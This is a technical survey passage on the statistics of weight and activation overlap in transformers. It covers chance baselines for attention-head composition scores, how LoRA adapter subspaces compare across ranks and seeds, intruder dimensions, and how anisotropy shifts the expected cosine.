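When all the singular values are equal, this agrees with the variance that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small, each with an effective rank of 64, would have a composition score within about 1% of 0.036 most of the time. If both had an effective rank of 4, the typical deviation would be about 18%. A score 20% above chance would therefore be remarkable for the first pair but ordinary for the second, and subtracting a constant does not correct for this difference.

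Elhage and colleagues also remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices do. Chance can't easily explain this, since the expected squared score is 1/d whatever the singular values are. The pattern would mean that heads tend to write to parts of the stream that later heads don't read. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily use separate subspaces, because each head needs only a small part of the stream.

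However, the remark accompanied the diagram that they later corrected. For random matrices of rank k, their faulty code produces scores that are too small by a factor of about √(k/d). The bug alone could therefore have put most heads below a baseline computed without it. The correction did not change their main finding that heads that continue repeated sequences rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

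### A tighter denominator

Two heads can't reach a composition score of 1 unless each has only one active direction. With k equal singular values the maximum is 1/√k, which is 0.125 in GPT-2 small, and it changes with the singular values. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a denominator that removes this limit. If the singular values of each matrix run from largest to smallest, then

‖BA‖² ≤ σ₁(A)²σ₁(B)² + σ₂(A)²σ₂(B)² + …

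Dividing ‖BA‖ by the square root of the right-hand side gives a score that reaches 1 when A writes along exactly the directions that B reads, in the same order of strength. This denominator is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, and much smaller for most pairs.

The change brings back the effect of rank on the chance level. The average of ‖BA‖² for unrelated matrices is still ‖A‖²‖B‖²/d, so the squared score now averages

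1 / (d × Σwᵢ(A)wᵢ(B))

With equal singular values, this is the larger of the two ranks divided by d, the same as for the normalized subspace overlap. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small would typically score 0.29 under the new formula, against 0.036 under the old one. The maximum also rises, from 0.125 to 1, so the best possible score is about 3.5 times chance under both formulas.

Using the tighter bound can change the ranking of pairs with the same shape, because each pair is compared with its own maximum. But the chance level then differs between pairs, so a single random baseline for the whole model no longer works.

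### Scores for single singular directions

Neither denominator helps if a head sends its signal through one direction out of 64. *Talking Heads* tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Ro Wang and colleagues had identified the heads that do this in 2023. A mover head, 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), copies a name from the sentence to the output. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer it away from the name that has appeared twice.

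The inhibition heads didn't reliably get higher composition scores with head 9.9 than random heads did, though they should have if the scores identified real connections. The researchers then split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces and scored each piece against the QK matrix of 9.9. In head 8.6, the piece with the third-largest singular value scored 5 standard deviations above the average piece. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each, and a head that detects duplicate words fed the inhibition heads through two pieces.

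The whole-matrix score could miss this because the squared score of a whole head is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by their energy shares. If one of 64 equal pieces scores five times chance and the others score exactly at chance, the whole head scores only 17% above chance. That would stand out against the 1% expected from random matrices, but the scores of real heads differ for many reasons. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the scores for value composition tend to fall as the matrices' norms rise (a rank correlation of −0.39), although the formula is supposed to remove the effect of overall size.

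Weighting by singular values makes the comparison worse when the important piece is not a strong one. The researchers measured how much more mover head 9.9 attends to the correct name than to the repeated one. The difference is normally about 0.7. It was still 0.3 when they kept only the piece of each inhibition head that composes most with 9.9, but 0.04 when they kept only the piece with the largest singular value. The strongest direction in these heads has little to do with the behaviour, but it gets the most weight in a weighted score.

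Scoring pieces separately removes the differences in rank between them, because each piece has rank one on the write side. It also multiplies the number of comparisons. An outlier of five standard deviations is convincing for a head that researchers already suspected. An unrelated head would contain one only about 1% of the time, even if the QK matrix of head 9.9 had a single dominant direction, which is the case where large chance scores are most common.

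A connection needs a higher score to stand out in a blind search. *Talking Heads* also looked for new connections by scoring all 6,912 pieces (108 × 64) of the heads before layer 9. Under a bell curve, the highest score among that many unrelated pieces would be nearly 4 standard deviations above the mean. The top result belonged to head 8.3, which attends to words that would fit next in the sentence. Steering along its strongest direction raised the mover head's attention to those words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

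Interventions support the original connections better. Deleting the best-scoring piece from a single inhibition head usually cut the attention difference by 7–14%, but it had little effect in head 7.3. The method also found no outlier between a previous-token head and the head that uses its output to continue repeated sequences, although other evidence supports that connection. A lack of outliers therefore doesn't show that two heads are unconnected, since they may communicate through many directions at once.

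### Ignoring the singular values

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead ignored the singular values, using a sum of squared cosines that treats all 64 directions equally. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how many of the top pairs involved the 36 heads, out of 144, that researchers have linked to the name task. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking.

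| Score | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| span only | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| composition score on the same two matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| standard composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The middle row isolates the effect of weighting because it uses the same output and query (or key, or value) matrices as the first row. The standard score also includes the other half of each head, and on average it does hardly better than chance. Span-only scores also beat the standard composition score on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. For output-to-value connections in GPT-2 small, however, two general-purpose similarity measures beat both kinds of score (0.409 and 0.428).

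One group improved the composition score by looking at single directions, and another by counting all directions equally. Both changes stop the largest singular values from dominating the result. Over all pairs of heads, the two types of score have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Researchers usually go on to study these top pairs, so the choice of score largely determines which connections they find.

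This doesn't make span-only scores better in general. The test covers one task and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that composition scores may reflect relationships that the name task doesn't involve. Their random baseline also has limits, because the spread of real scores visibly differs from the theoretical spread even for the pairing of weights closest to the baseline.

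### Are singular directions the right pieces?

Scoring pieces separately assumes that each singular vector corresponds to something the network represents, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two singular vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, and if they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors a long way. Singular vectors are also always at right angles to each other, but a network may represent concepts with directions that aren't.

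In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when the assumption holds. They trained a small model to store 20 features, each with its own direction, in 10 dimensions. They also trained an attention head to respond when one particular feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. The head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond with different strengths to 20 pairs of features. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the strengths.

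Franco and colleagues prove that the alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly over all directions and the head responds to a single pair, and approximate when the features overlap only slightly. If the head responds to several pairs, the features it uses also have to become nearly orthogonal, which happened during training in the small models. These results cover heads that respond to fewer features than they have dimensions. A head that responds to more features than it has dimensions can't give each one its own singular vector.

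In real models, nobody can directly check whether a head's singular vectors match the features it uses, so Franco and colleagues tested one consequence of such a match. If the vectors match, only a few singular vectors should account for the head's attention to any given token. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) reported it earlier for GPT-2 small on the name task, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to trace the circuit behind a single prompt.

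Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the idea to MLPs and chose directions by their effect instead of their overlap. They gave every singular direction in every head and MLP a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions unchanged while switching off as many directions as possible. On the name task and two others, a small subset of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour. Some heads thought to have a single function, including the mover heads, used separate directions for several functions. A procedure like this needs no chance level for overlap, but it needs examples of the behaviour, whereas a composition score can be computed from the weights alone.

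Many larger models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose. *Talking Heads* suggests scoring the query and key matrices separately, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, studied ten models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared singular vectors with the model's activations instead of with other weights. Words with more specific meanings, such as famous names, had larger projections onto the directions that heads read from when they copy information. Real activations are therefore spread unevenly across a head's directions, whereas every chance level in this section assumes an even spread.

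## What do overlap scores between LoRA adapters mean at different ranks?

LoRA adapters are well suited to studying the effect of rank because a researcher can train the same model on the same data twice and change only the rank, r. But comparing the adapters is complicated because many different pairs of matrices A and B describe the same adapter, and adapters that start from the same random numbers resemble each other even before training.

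### Many factors, one adapter

For any adapter BA and any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so the factors BR and R⁻¹A produce exactly the same model as B and A.

Suppose a rank-2 adapter's B has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its A has rows a₁ and a₂. If we replace the second column of B with the sum of both columns, (1, 1, 0), and the first row of A with a₁ − a₂, the product BA stays the same. But the cosine between the second column and our earlier direction g = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) rises from 0.67 to 0.94. A different R would turn that column into (1, −1, 0), which has a cosine of 0 with g. The projection energy of g on the span of B is 8/9 in all three cases.

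The best cosine between a behaviour's direction and a column of B therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent factorizations the training run reached. *GPart* (2026) gives the general rule that a quantity that changes with R is a property of the factorization rather than the adapter. Ablations have the same problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers deleting one column of B together with the matching row of A. Depending on R, the resulting change in BA can have any size from the smallest nonzero singular value of BA upwards, so the claim that an adapter's third component carries the behaviour has no fixed meaning. Rank-1 adapters avoid this problem because R is then a single number, which can only rescale or flip the two vectors.

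The product BA and the spans of B and A don't depend on R. *W2T* (2026) proves that the singular value decomposition of BA is the same for every choice of factors. Computing it takes little computation beyond finding orthonormal bases for the columns of B and the rows of A, then decomposing the r × r matrix that connects them. If the singular values are all different, the directions are unique except for their signs. The output and value matrices in attention heads have the same ambiguity, which is one reason to analyse the OV product instead of each matrix separately.

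### Overlap that comes from the starting point

B starts at zero and A starts with random numbers. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) derives the first update. A doesn't move, because its gradient contains B as a factor, while each column of B becomes a combination of the gradients at the matrix's output. Two adapters with different random A's therefore begin with B's built from the same output gradients, so we should expect B to be more consistent between runs than A.

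Earlier work found that A matrices from different tasks look alike and took this as a sign of shared knowledge. Some methods for training several adapters at once use a single A for all of them. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested whether shared knowledge explains the similarity by training adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and on summarization, with either the same or different random seeds. They scored similarity using the principal angles between subspaces.

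Ban and Ji found that the A matrices were highly similar when adapters shared a seed, even if their tasks differed, but showed little similarity across seeds, even on the same task. The B matrices were more alike than the A matrices across both seeds and tasks. They also found that A barely changed during training, while B accounted for nearly all of the change in direction.

The chance level r/d is the wrong baseline for adapters that share a seed, because their A matrices are identical before training. A final overlap slightly below 1 shows only that training has not moved them far apart. If A hardly moves, even the columns of B are roughly comparable, because each column multiplies nearly the same projection of the input in both adapters.

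Ban and Ji then tested which matrix is more useful to share. Eight clients each trained on their own language task and sent only one of the two matrices to a server for averaging. The average score for word overlap with the correct answers was 66.3 when the clients shared B and 44.3 when they shared A.

The matrix A may change more in other settings. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, trained rank-16 adapters on seven versions of an image model that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They compared the products BA to avoid the ambiguity of the factors B and A, and joined the entries from all 24 adapted matrices into one vector of about 14 million numbers.

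| Pair of adapters for the same task | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| random vectors (expected) | 0.00021 |
| different pretrained models | 0.00134 |
| same pretrained model, different seeds | 0.424 |

The adapters from different models are nearly orthogonal, as Watanabe and colleagues say, but their cosine is six times the chance level. Rank doesn't explain this excess, since randomly oriented matrices have the same typical cosine at any rank. Part of the excess could come from an uneven spread of energy over the 24 matrices. If the same six matrices held all the energy in both adapters, the chance level would double.

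The last row shows that the A matrices must have learned something in these runs, because the products are too similar for both A matrices to have stayed close to different random starting points. The cosine between two products can't exceed the largest principal cosine between their input subspaces. For unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, that limit is about 0.29, well below the observed 0.424.

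Watanabe and colleagues also summed the seven adapters for each task and applied the result to all seven models. Average accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.3% when each model used only its own adapter. This suggests that the nearly orthogonal adapters don't interfere with each other. But one rank-16 adapter trained jointly on all seven models reached 89.3%, so the near-orthogonality doesn't show that the models need different updates.

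### How much of the original matrix lies in an adapter's subspaces?

Hu and colleagues asked how the adapter for a query matrix W_q in GPT-3 relates to W_q itself. They put the r directions the adapter writes to in the columns of a matrix U and the r directions it reads from in the columns of a matrix V. The norm of the r × r matrix UᵀW_qV measures how strongly W_q already maps those input directions to those output directions. They computed this norm for adapters of rank 4 and 64, for random subspaces, and for the strongest singular directions of W_q, which give the highest possible value.

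The random values follow from the chance formula for projections. A random r-dimensional subspace keeps r/d of a matrix's energy on average. Restricting both the output and the input keeps (r/d)² of it, so the norm is about

(r/d) × ‖W_q‖

Projecting W_q onto random r-dimensional subspaces on both sides leaves a Frobenius norm of about r‖W_q‖/d. With d = 12,288 and ‖W_q‖ = 61.95, that is 0.020 for rank 4 and 0.32 for rank 64. Hu and colleagues measured 0.02 and 0.33.

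| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm in the adapter's subspaces | 0.32 | 1.90 | How much of W_q acts within these subspaces? |
| Norm in random subspaces | 0.02 | 0.33 | |
| Highest possible norm | 21.67 | 37.71 | |
| Adapter divided by chance | 16 | 6 | Does W_q connect these directions more strongly than random ones? |
| Adapter as a share of the maximum | 1.5% | 5.0% | Are these the strongest directions of W_q? |

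The raw norm is six times higher at rank 64, but the ratio to chance falls from 16 to 6, and the share of the maximum more than triples. These measures capture different things, so which adapter is more aligned with W_q depends on the measure chosen. The raw norm rises largely because the larger matrix has 4,096 entries instead of 16. The ratio to chance falls because the average entry at rank 64 is closer to what chance would produce. The share of the maximum rises, but it is so low at both ranks that neither adapter mainly repeats what W_q already does most strongly.

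Hu and colleagues suggest that an adapter's weaker directions may be mostly random noise from training. If the rank-64 adapter consisted of the rank-4 adapter's directions plus 60 random ones, projecting W_q onto its directions would give a norm of about 0.45, assuming that W_q treats the original four as ordinary directions. The actual norm is 1.90, which uniformly random directions can't explain. But the 60 extra directions needn't all be meaningful. The largest singular value of W_q is at least 10.8, so one pair of directions with cosines of 0.42 to the strongest input and output directions of W_q would be enough to produce 1.90. Training noise is also unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions, since it comes from real activations and gradients.

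*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* divides the adapter's norm by the norm of W_q projected onto the adapter's subspaces, and calls the result an amplification factor. It is 21.5 at rank 4 and about 2 at rank 64. The paper interprets the first number as a sign that the adapter strongly amplifies features that W_q contains but doesn't emphasize, and the second as evidence that most directions in the larger adapter get little amplification.

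Comparison with random adapters makes both readings doubtful. A randomly oriented adapter with the same norm would have an amplification factor of about 340 at rank 4 and about 11 at rank 64. A high factor may therefore just mean that W_q does almost nothing in the adapter's directions, which is also true of random directions. Most of the drop between the two ranks would occur without any learning, because the factor's denominator grows in proportion to r. W_q is more active in the adapters' subspaces than in random ones, which is better evidence that the adapters build on it.

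They also compare the adapter's top 4 directions with the top 10% of W_q's directions. The overlap "barely exceeds 0.2", which they cite as evidence that W_q doesn't emphasize the adapter's directions. But a random subspace would have an overlap of 0.1 with a tenth of all directions, with random variation of only about 0.002, so the measured overlap is about twice the chance level. Most of the adapter's subspace does lie outside the directions W_q emphasizes, but a smaller share than expected by chance.

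### The same task at ranks 8 and 64

Hu and colleagues also compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 adapter. They computed the normalized subspace overlap between the top i singular directions of the first adapter's A matrix and the top j of the second's. The overlap expected by chance here is max(i, j)/12,288.

The top directions had a similarity above 0.5, while the others overlapped far less. The chance level for a single pair of directions is 0.00008, so the top match is more than 6,000 times chance. A low score elsewhere isn't evidence of noise, because it can still be well above chance. For the full subspaces (i = 8, j = 64), the chance level is 0.005, so a similarity of 0.05 would be nearly ten times chance, although it would look close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

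Because the score is divided by the smaller of the two dimensions, it can't fall when i is fixed and j grows beyond i, since the second subspace only gains directions. When i grows instead, each new direction enters the average and can lower the score. If the two adapters shared one direction exactly and the others were unrelated, the score would drop from 1 for the top pair to 0.13 for the full subspaces.

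Hu and colleagues decomposed A alone instead of the product BA, so the order of their directions depends on how BA is factored. Replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, for any invertible R, leaves BA unchanged. The span of A's rows also stays the same, but its singular values can change, and some R would make them all equal and leave no top direction. Decomposing BA would avoid this problem. In practice, the order from A still carries some information. The rows of a random A with r far below d are nearly orthogonal and of nearly equal length, so any direction that stands out after training probably grew during it.

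Shared initialization can't explain all of this overlap. Hu and colleagues also found common directions between two rank-64 adapters trained from different seeds, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix. This is compatible with the low similarity Ban and Ji found between A matrices across seeds, because two rank-64 subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise unrelated have an average squared cosine of only about 0.02.

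The accuracy figures separately support the claim that a low rank is enough. On a task of translating questions into database queries, adapters on the query and value matrices reached 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Adapters on the query matrix alone reached 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, with no improvement at higher ranks.

Adapters also don't use their full rank evenly. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found that standard adapters effectively use about 145 directions at rank 256 and 265 at rank 512. They prove that the participation ratio used here is never larger than their entropy-based measure. Weighted scores for such adapters therefore vary more by chance than the nominal rank suggests.

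### Intruder dimensions

The comparisons so far use the adapter alone, but Shuttleworth and colleagues added the adapter to the original weights and examined the singular vectors of the result. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. The cosine's sign is ignored because a singular vector can point either way. They checked the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix, at many values of ε.

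In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared in adapters of rank up to 256. The rank-2,048 adapter, tested on mathematics, had none. In RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, intruder dimensions appeared consistently up to rank 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9.

A vector can have a low cosine with every member of an orthonormal basis, even though the basis spans the whole space. Its squared cosines with the n basis vectors must add up to 1, but they can be spread evenly. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that the best match can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096. A random vector's best match is higher because its squared cosines are uneven. The largest of its 4,096 cosines is typically about 3.8 times the root-mean-square value of 1/64, or 0.06. For the 768 dimensions of RoBERTa-base, the typical best match is 0.12.

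Thresholds such as 0.5 are far above chance. A vector whose highest cosine with any original singular vector is 0.4 would count as an intruder, although a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would practically never match one so well. No single original direction accounts for an intruder dimension, but it may still be closely related to the original weights. For example, an equal mixture of four original singular vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder at any threshold above 0.5 even though it lies entirely in their span.

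Such mixtures easily arise when singular values are close together, so the outcome can depend on which vectors a test includes. Sawada and Goyal used all the input-side singular vectors of three down-projections in a small Qwen model, with a threshold of 0.9. They weighted each vector by its singular value and found that vectors without a close match made up 0.96 of the total after LoRA training and 0.94 after training the full matrices. These results are nearly the same, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues saw a sharp difference between the two methods. Including weaker vectors can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Shuttleworth and colleagues also included them in a separate test and still found more intruders with LoRA, whatever proportion of the vectors they examined. The two studies also used different models and training data.

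*VeFA* (2025) notes that reordering a network's neurons can change the cosines between singular vectors without changing the network's behaviour, so a low cosine need not mean that the model has lost anything. This objection would be decisive for two networks trained separately, but it matters less here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and is unlikely to swap neurons.

Higher-rank adapters may produce fewer intruders because their top singular values are smaller. Adding a weak random rank-1 matrix to a weight matrix slightly rotates the existing singular vectors. If the added matrix has a large enough singular value, the sum gains a new leading singular vector close to the random direction. An adapter with a fixed norm and equal singular values has a top singular value proportional to 1/√r, so raising the rank from 16 to 256 reduces that value to a quarter. The results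 of Shuttleworth and colleagues fit this explanation. When they used a fixed scaling constant (α = 8) instead of one that grows with the rank (α = 2r), the adapters had much lower effective ranks, and even those with very high rank produced intruders.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, turned this idea into a null model. They used only the singular values of each layer's original matrix to calculate how strong a randomly placed update must be before it creates an intruder. They then scaled real adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which a vector with a best match below 0.5 first appeared among the top ten. Across 18 adapters of ranks 16 and 256, the predicted strength was within a factor of two of the observed strength on 82% of layers.

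That figure is less impressive because assigning every layer the median observed threshold for its adapter also reaches 83%, though doing so requires running the experiment first. The prediction does help identify which layers are at risk. At the adapters' normal strength, it separated layers with intruders from those without, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

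Randomly placed updates become intruders at roughly the same strength as trained ones, so the number of intruders depends more on an update's strength relative to the original matrix than on what its directions represent. The number also varies greatly with the original matrix. Among rank-256 adapters at normal strength, no layers had intruders in OLMo-2, but 91% did in Mistral. Trained adapters differ somewhat from random ones in that their intruders appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Xie and Alanwar attribute the gap to trained updates aligning with the original directions and to adapters having several strong directions, any of which can cross the threshold first.

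Intruder dimensions can still have real effects. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest one in each matrix to 30% of its size in a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics. Accuracy on the task fell by only 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text fell by a third. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased the damage. This evidence concerns the particular vectors they changed and doesn't depend on a chance level for cosines.

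The proportion of unmatched directions is a weaker guide to forgetting. Sawada and Goyal added a training penalty that made adapters use their directions more evenly. At rank 896, the penalty cut perplexity on Wikipedia-style text from 19.6 to 14.6 (lower is better), even though the weighted proportion of unmatched directions rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

### Rank-1 updates from reinforcement learning

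Rank-1 updates avoid the ambiguity of the factors, but different measures of their overlap can still conflict. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares a rank-1 adapter with the strongest rank-1 piece of the weight difference from full training, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The cosine between the two matrices was close to zero, but the angle between their output directions was consistently smaller than the angle between their input directions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the matrices have little overall correlation but tend to align on the output side.

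For rank-1 matrices these measures are not independent. If the adapter is abᵀ and the other piece is uvᵀ, all with unit vectors, the matrix cosine is

(a·u)(b·v)

which is the product of the output cosine and the input cosine. With angles of 60° on the output side and 89° on the input side, it is only 0.009. A matrix cosine near zero is therefore compatible with strong alignment on one side.

The formula printed in the paper also takes the norm of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, whereas a cosine requires the sum of those products. With this formula, two identical rank-1 matrices of size 3,584 × 3,584 whose entries all have the same magnitude would score 1/3,584, or about 0.0003, instead of 1. If the code follows the formula, readers can't infer anything about alignment from a score near zero.

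The angle expected by chance has to be calculated separately for the input and output sides, because many weight matrices aren't square. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for this comparison, the key and value matrices have 3,584 inputs and 512 outputs. Unrelated directions are on average 88.0° apart on the output side and 89.2° apart on the input side, so the output angle is smaller by chance. The output angle is also smaller by chance for down-projections (89.2° versus 89.7°), while for up-projections the input angle is smaller.

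Ye and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to reinforcement learning, which they think mainly adjusts how the model selects its outputs. The usual LoRA initialization could also explain it. The input vector starts with random values and may barely move, as Ban and Ji observed for A, while the output vector starts at zero and takes its direction from the gradients. One could distinguish between these explanations by training an adapter whose output vector starts with random values and whose input vector starts at zero. If the angles are then smaller on the input side, the asymmetry comes from the initialization.

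## How does anisotropy change the overlap to expect?

Most of the chance levels in the previous sections are calculated as if every direction in the residual stream were equally likely. Real activations are anisotropic: they point in some directions more often than others. They usually share a large common component, and their variation around it is concentrated along a few axes. The common component raises the average cosine between unrelated activations, while the concentrated variation spreads their cosines more widely around that average. Correcting for one of these effects can leave the other in place.

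### A shared mean and uneven variance

Suppose that activations have mean m and covariance matrix S, and write tr S for the total variance. If we draw two activations independently, the parts that vary around the mean cancel on average, so the dot product averages |m|². Each squared length averages |m|² + tr S. The expected cosine is therefore about

|m|² / (|m|² + tr S)

If the mean activation accounts for 60% of the average squared length, unrelated activations have an average cosine of about 0.6, however many dimensions the residual stream has.

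Now suppose that m is zero. The average cosine is then 0, but single pairs can still have large cosines of either sign. The squared dot product averages tr(S²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S, which gives

expected squared cosine ≈ tr(S²) / (tr S)²

The inverse of the right-hand side is the effective dimension, which replaces d in the formulas for two directions. It is the same participation ratio that gave the effective rank of a weight matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) both use it to count the directions that activations occupy.

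The average cosine can fail to reflect uneven variance. If all activations lay on one line through the origin, half of them pointing each way, the average would be 0 even though every pair had a cosine of 1 or −1. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, which measures how evenly a set of vectors uses its dimensions. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses another common measure, the length of the average activation divided by the average activation length. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio, so reporting the two together adds little information about the variance.

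Both formulas are approximate when activation lengths vary, because they divide one average by another. They become exact if every activation is first scaled to length 1. The average cosine is then the squared length of the mean of the scaled vectors u, and the average squared cosine is tr(M²), where M is the average of uuᵀ.

For a module that writes to a k-dimensional subspace, let P be the matrix that projects onto that subspace. If a direction comes from the same distribution as the activations, with the mean removed, its expected projection energy is about

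tr(PS) / tr S

which is the share of the variance that lies in the module's subspace. This replaces k/d. If the module's own orientation is uniformly random, the average over modules is still k/d, whatever S is. Anisotropy raises the expected overlap only when the module and the direction favour the same axes.

Module directions are often biased towards the dominant axes, since something in the network has to write those axes into the residual stream. The gradient for a LoRA adapter's A matrix is a combination of input activations, so the directions A learns tend towards the axes along which those inputs are large.

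### One dominant axis in 5,120 dimensions

Take a stream with the width of Llama 2 13B. Let one axis hold 20% of the variance and let the other 5,119 share the rest equally. The squared shares add up to

0.2² + 5,119 × (0.8/5,119)² = 0.04 + 0.000125

so the effective dimension is about 25. The typical cosine between unrelated vectors rises from 0.014 to 0.2. For normally distributed activations the exact figure is about 0.16, because a vector that extends far along the dominant axis is also longer than average, and dividing by its length shrinks the largest dot products.

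The effect on a module depends on its rank and on whether its subspace contains the dominant axis:

| Module | k/d | Expected energy with the axis | Expected energy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rank-1 adapter | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.00016 |
| rank-32 adapter | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| attention head (128) | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.020 |
| expert (1,536) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

An expert that contains the dominant axis has an expected energy about 1.5 times k/d. The figure is nearly 9 times k/d for an attention head and about 1,000 times for a rank-1 adapter. Dividing by k/d therefore favours narrow modules that happen to write along that axis, even if they align with it only weakly. A rank-1 adapter with a cosine of 0.1 to the axis has an expected energy 11 times k/d.

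Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, wanted to start LoRA adapters in a useful subspace. They measured how much of the variation between class averages falls inside eight-dimensional subspaces of BERT-base's 768-dimensional activation space. A random subspace captures about 1% on average. The activations' top eight principal components, the orthogonal directions with the most variance, captured up to 84%.

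That is 80 times k/d, but those eight components also hold 38–46% of all the variance in the activations. If the class averages were scattered like any other activations, we would expect about 40% of their variation there. The best result is thus about twice the chance level that allows for anisotropy. (The effective rank in that paper is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. It would be 5 in the worked example instead of 25, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable.)

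### How uneven are real activations?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose until any two words pointed in almost the same direction in the last layer.

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so we can see which coordinates produce the similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each coordinate's contribution in four models with 768 coordinates each. Three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine in the last layer of GPT-2, and a single coordinate supplied more than 99% in the penultimate layer of XLNet. Training evidently makes some coordinates dominate, though none has to. Timkey and van Schijndel cite work that traces much of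 the problem to the scaling factors in layer normalization.

These coordinates also determine which pairs of words look most similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted three of them from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. In BERT's penultimate layer, the figure was 5% after they deleted one coordinate. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero inside GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions. The values of these coordinates mostly reflected whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

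The reason activations share a direction is less clear. One explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words the same way. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found high average cosines in models that read characters, audio or images, which rare words can't fully explain. Most of the convolutional image models they tested were nearly isotropic. Godey et al. suggest that attention itself favours a shared direction. As BERT models trained, the average query and the average key of most heads drifted into the same or opposite directions. This increases the size of their dot products, which lets a head concentrate on a few tokens.

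Godey and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. Attention also can't be the only source of anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that uses a running state instead of attention, and found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states for ten unrelated sentences. Averaging the same model's outputs over each sentence gave a cosine of only 0.45, so the result depends heavily on which vectors one compares.

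The average cosine between activations depends on the length of their mean relative to their own lengths, which can grow from layer to layer. Once we scale the activations to length 1, the average cosine is by definition the squared length of their mean. Godey and colleagues also report that in some models the length of the unscaled mean doesn't track the average cosine across layers. They conclude that a shared mean doesn't always explain anisotropy, but the missing correlation doesn't point to another cause.

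They also compare the averages with the cosine that only 5% of unrelated pairs exceed in an isotropic space. By the formulas given earlier, this threshold is about 0.41 in 16 dimensions, 0.06 in 768 and 0.018 in 8,192. The averages for most transformers are far above it. This test is lenient because the threshold applies to a single pair, while an average over 10,000 independent pairs in an isotropic 768-dimensional space would almost always fall within 0.001 of zero.

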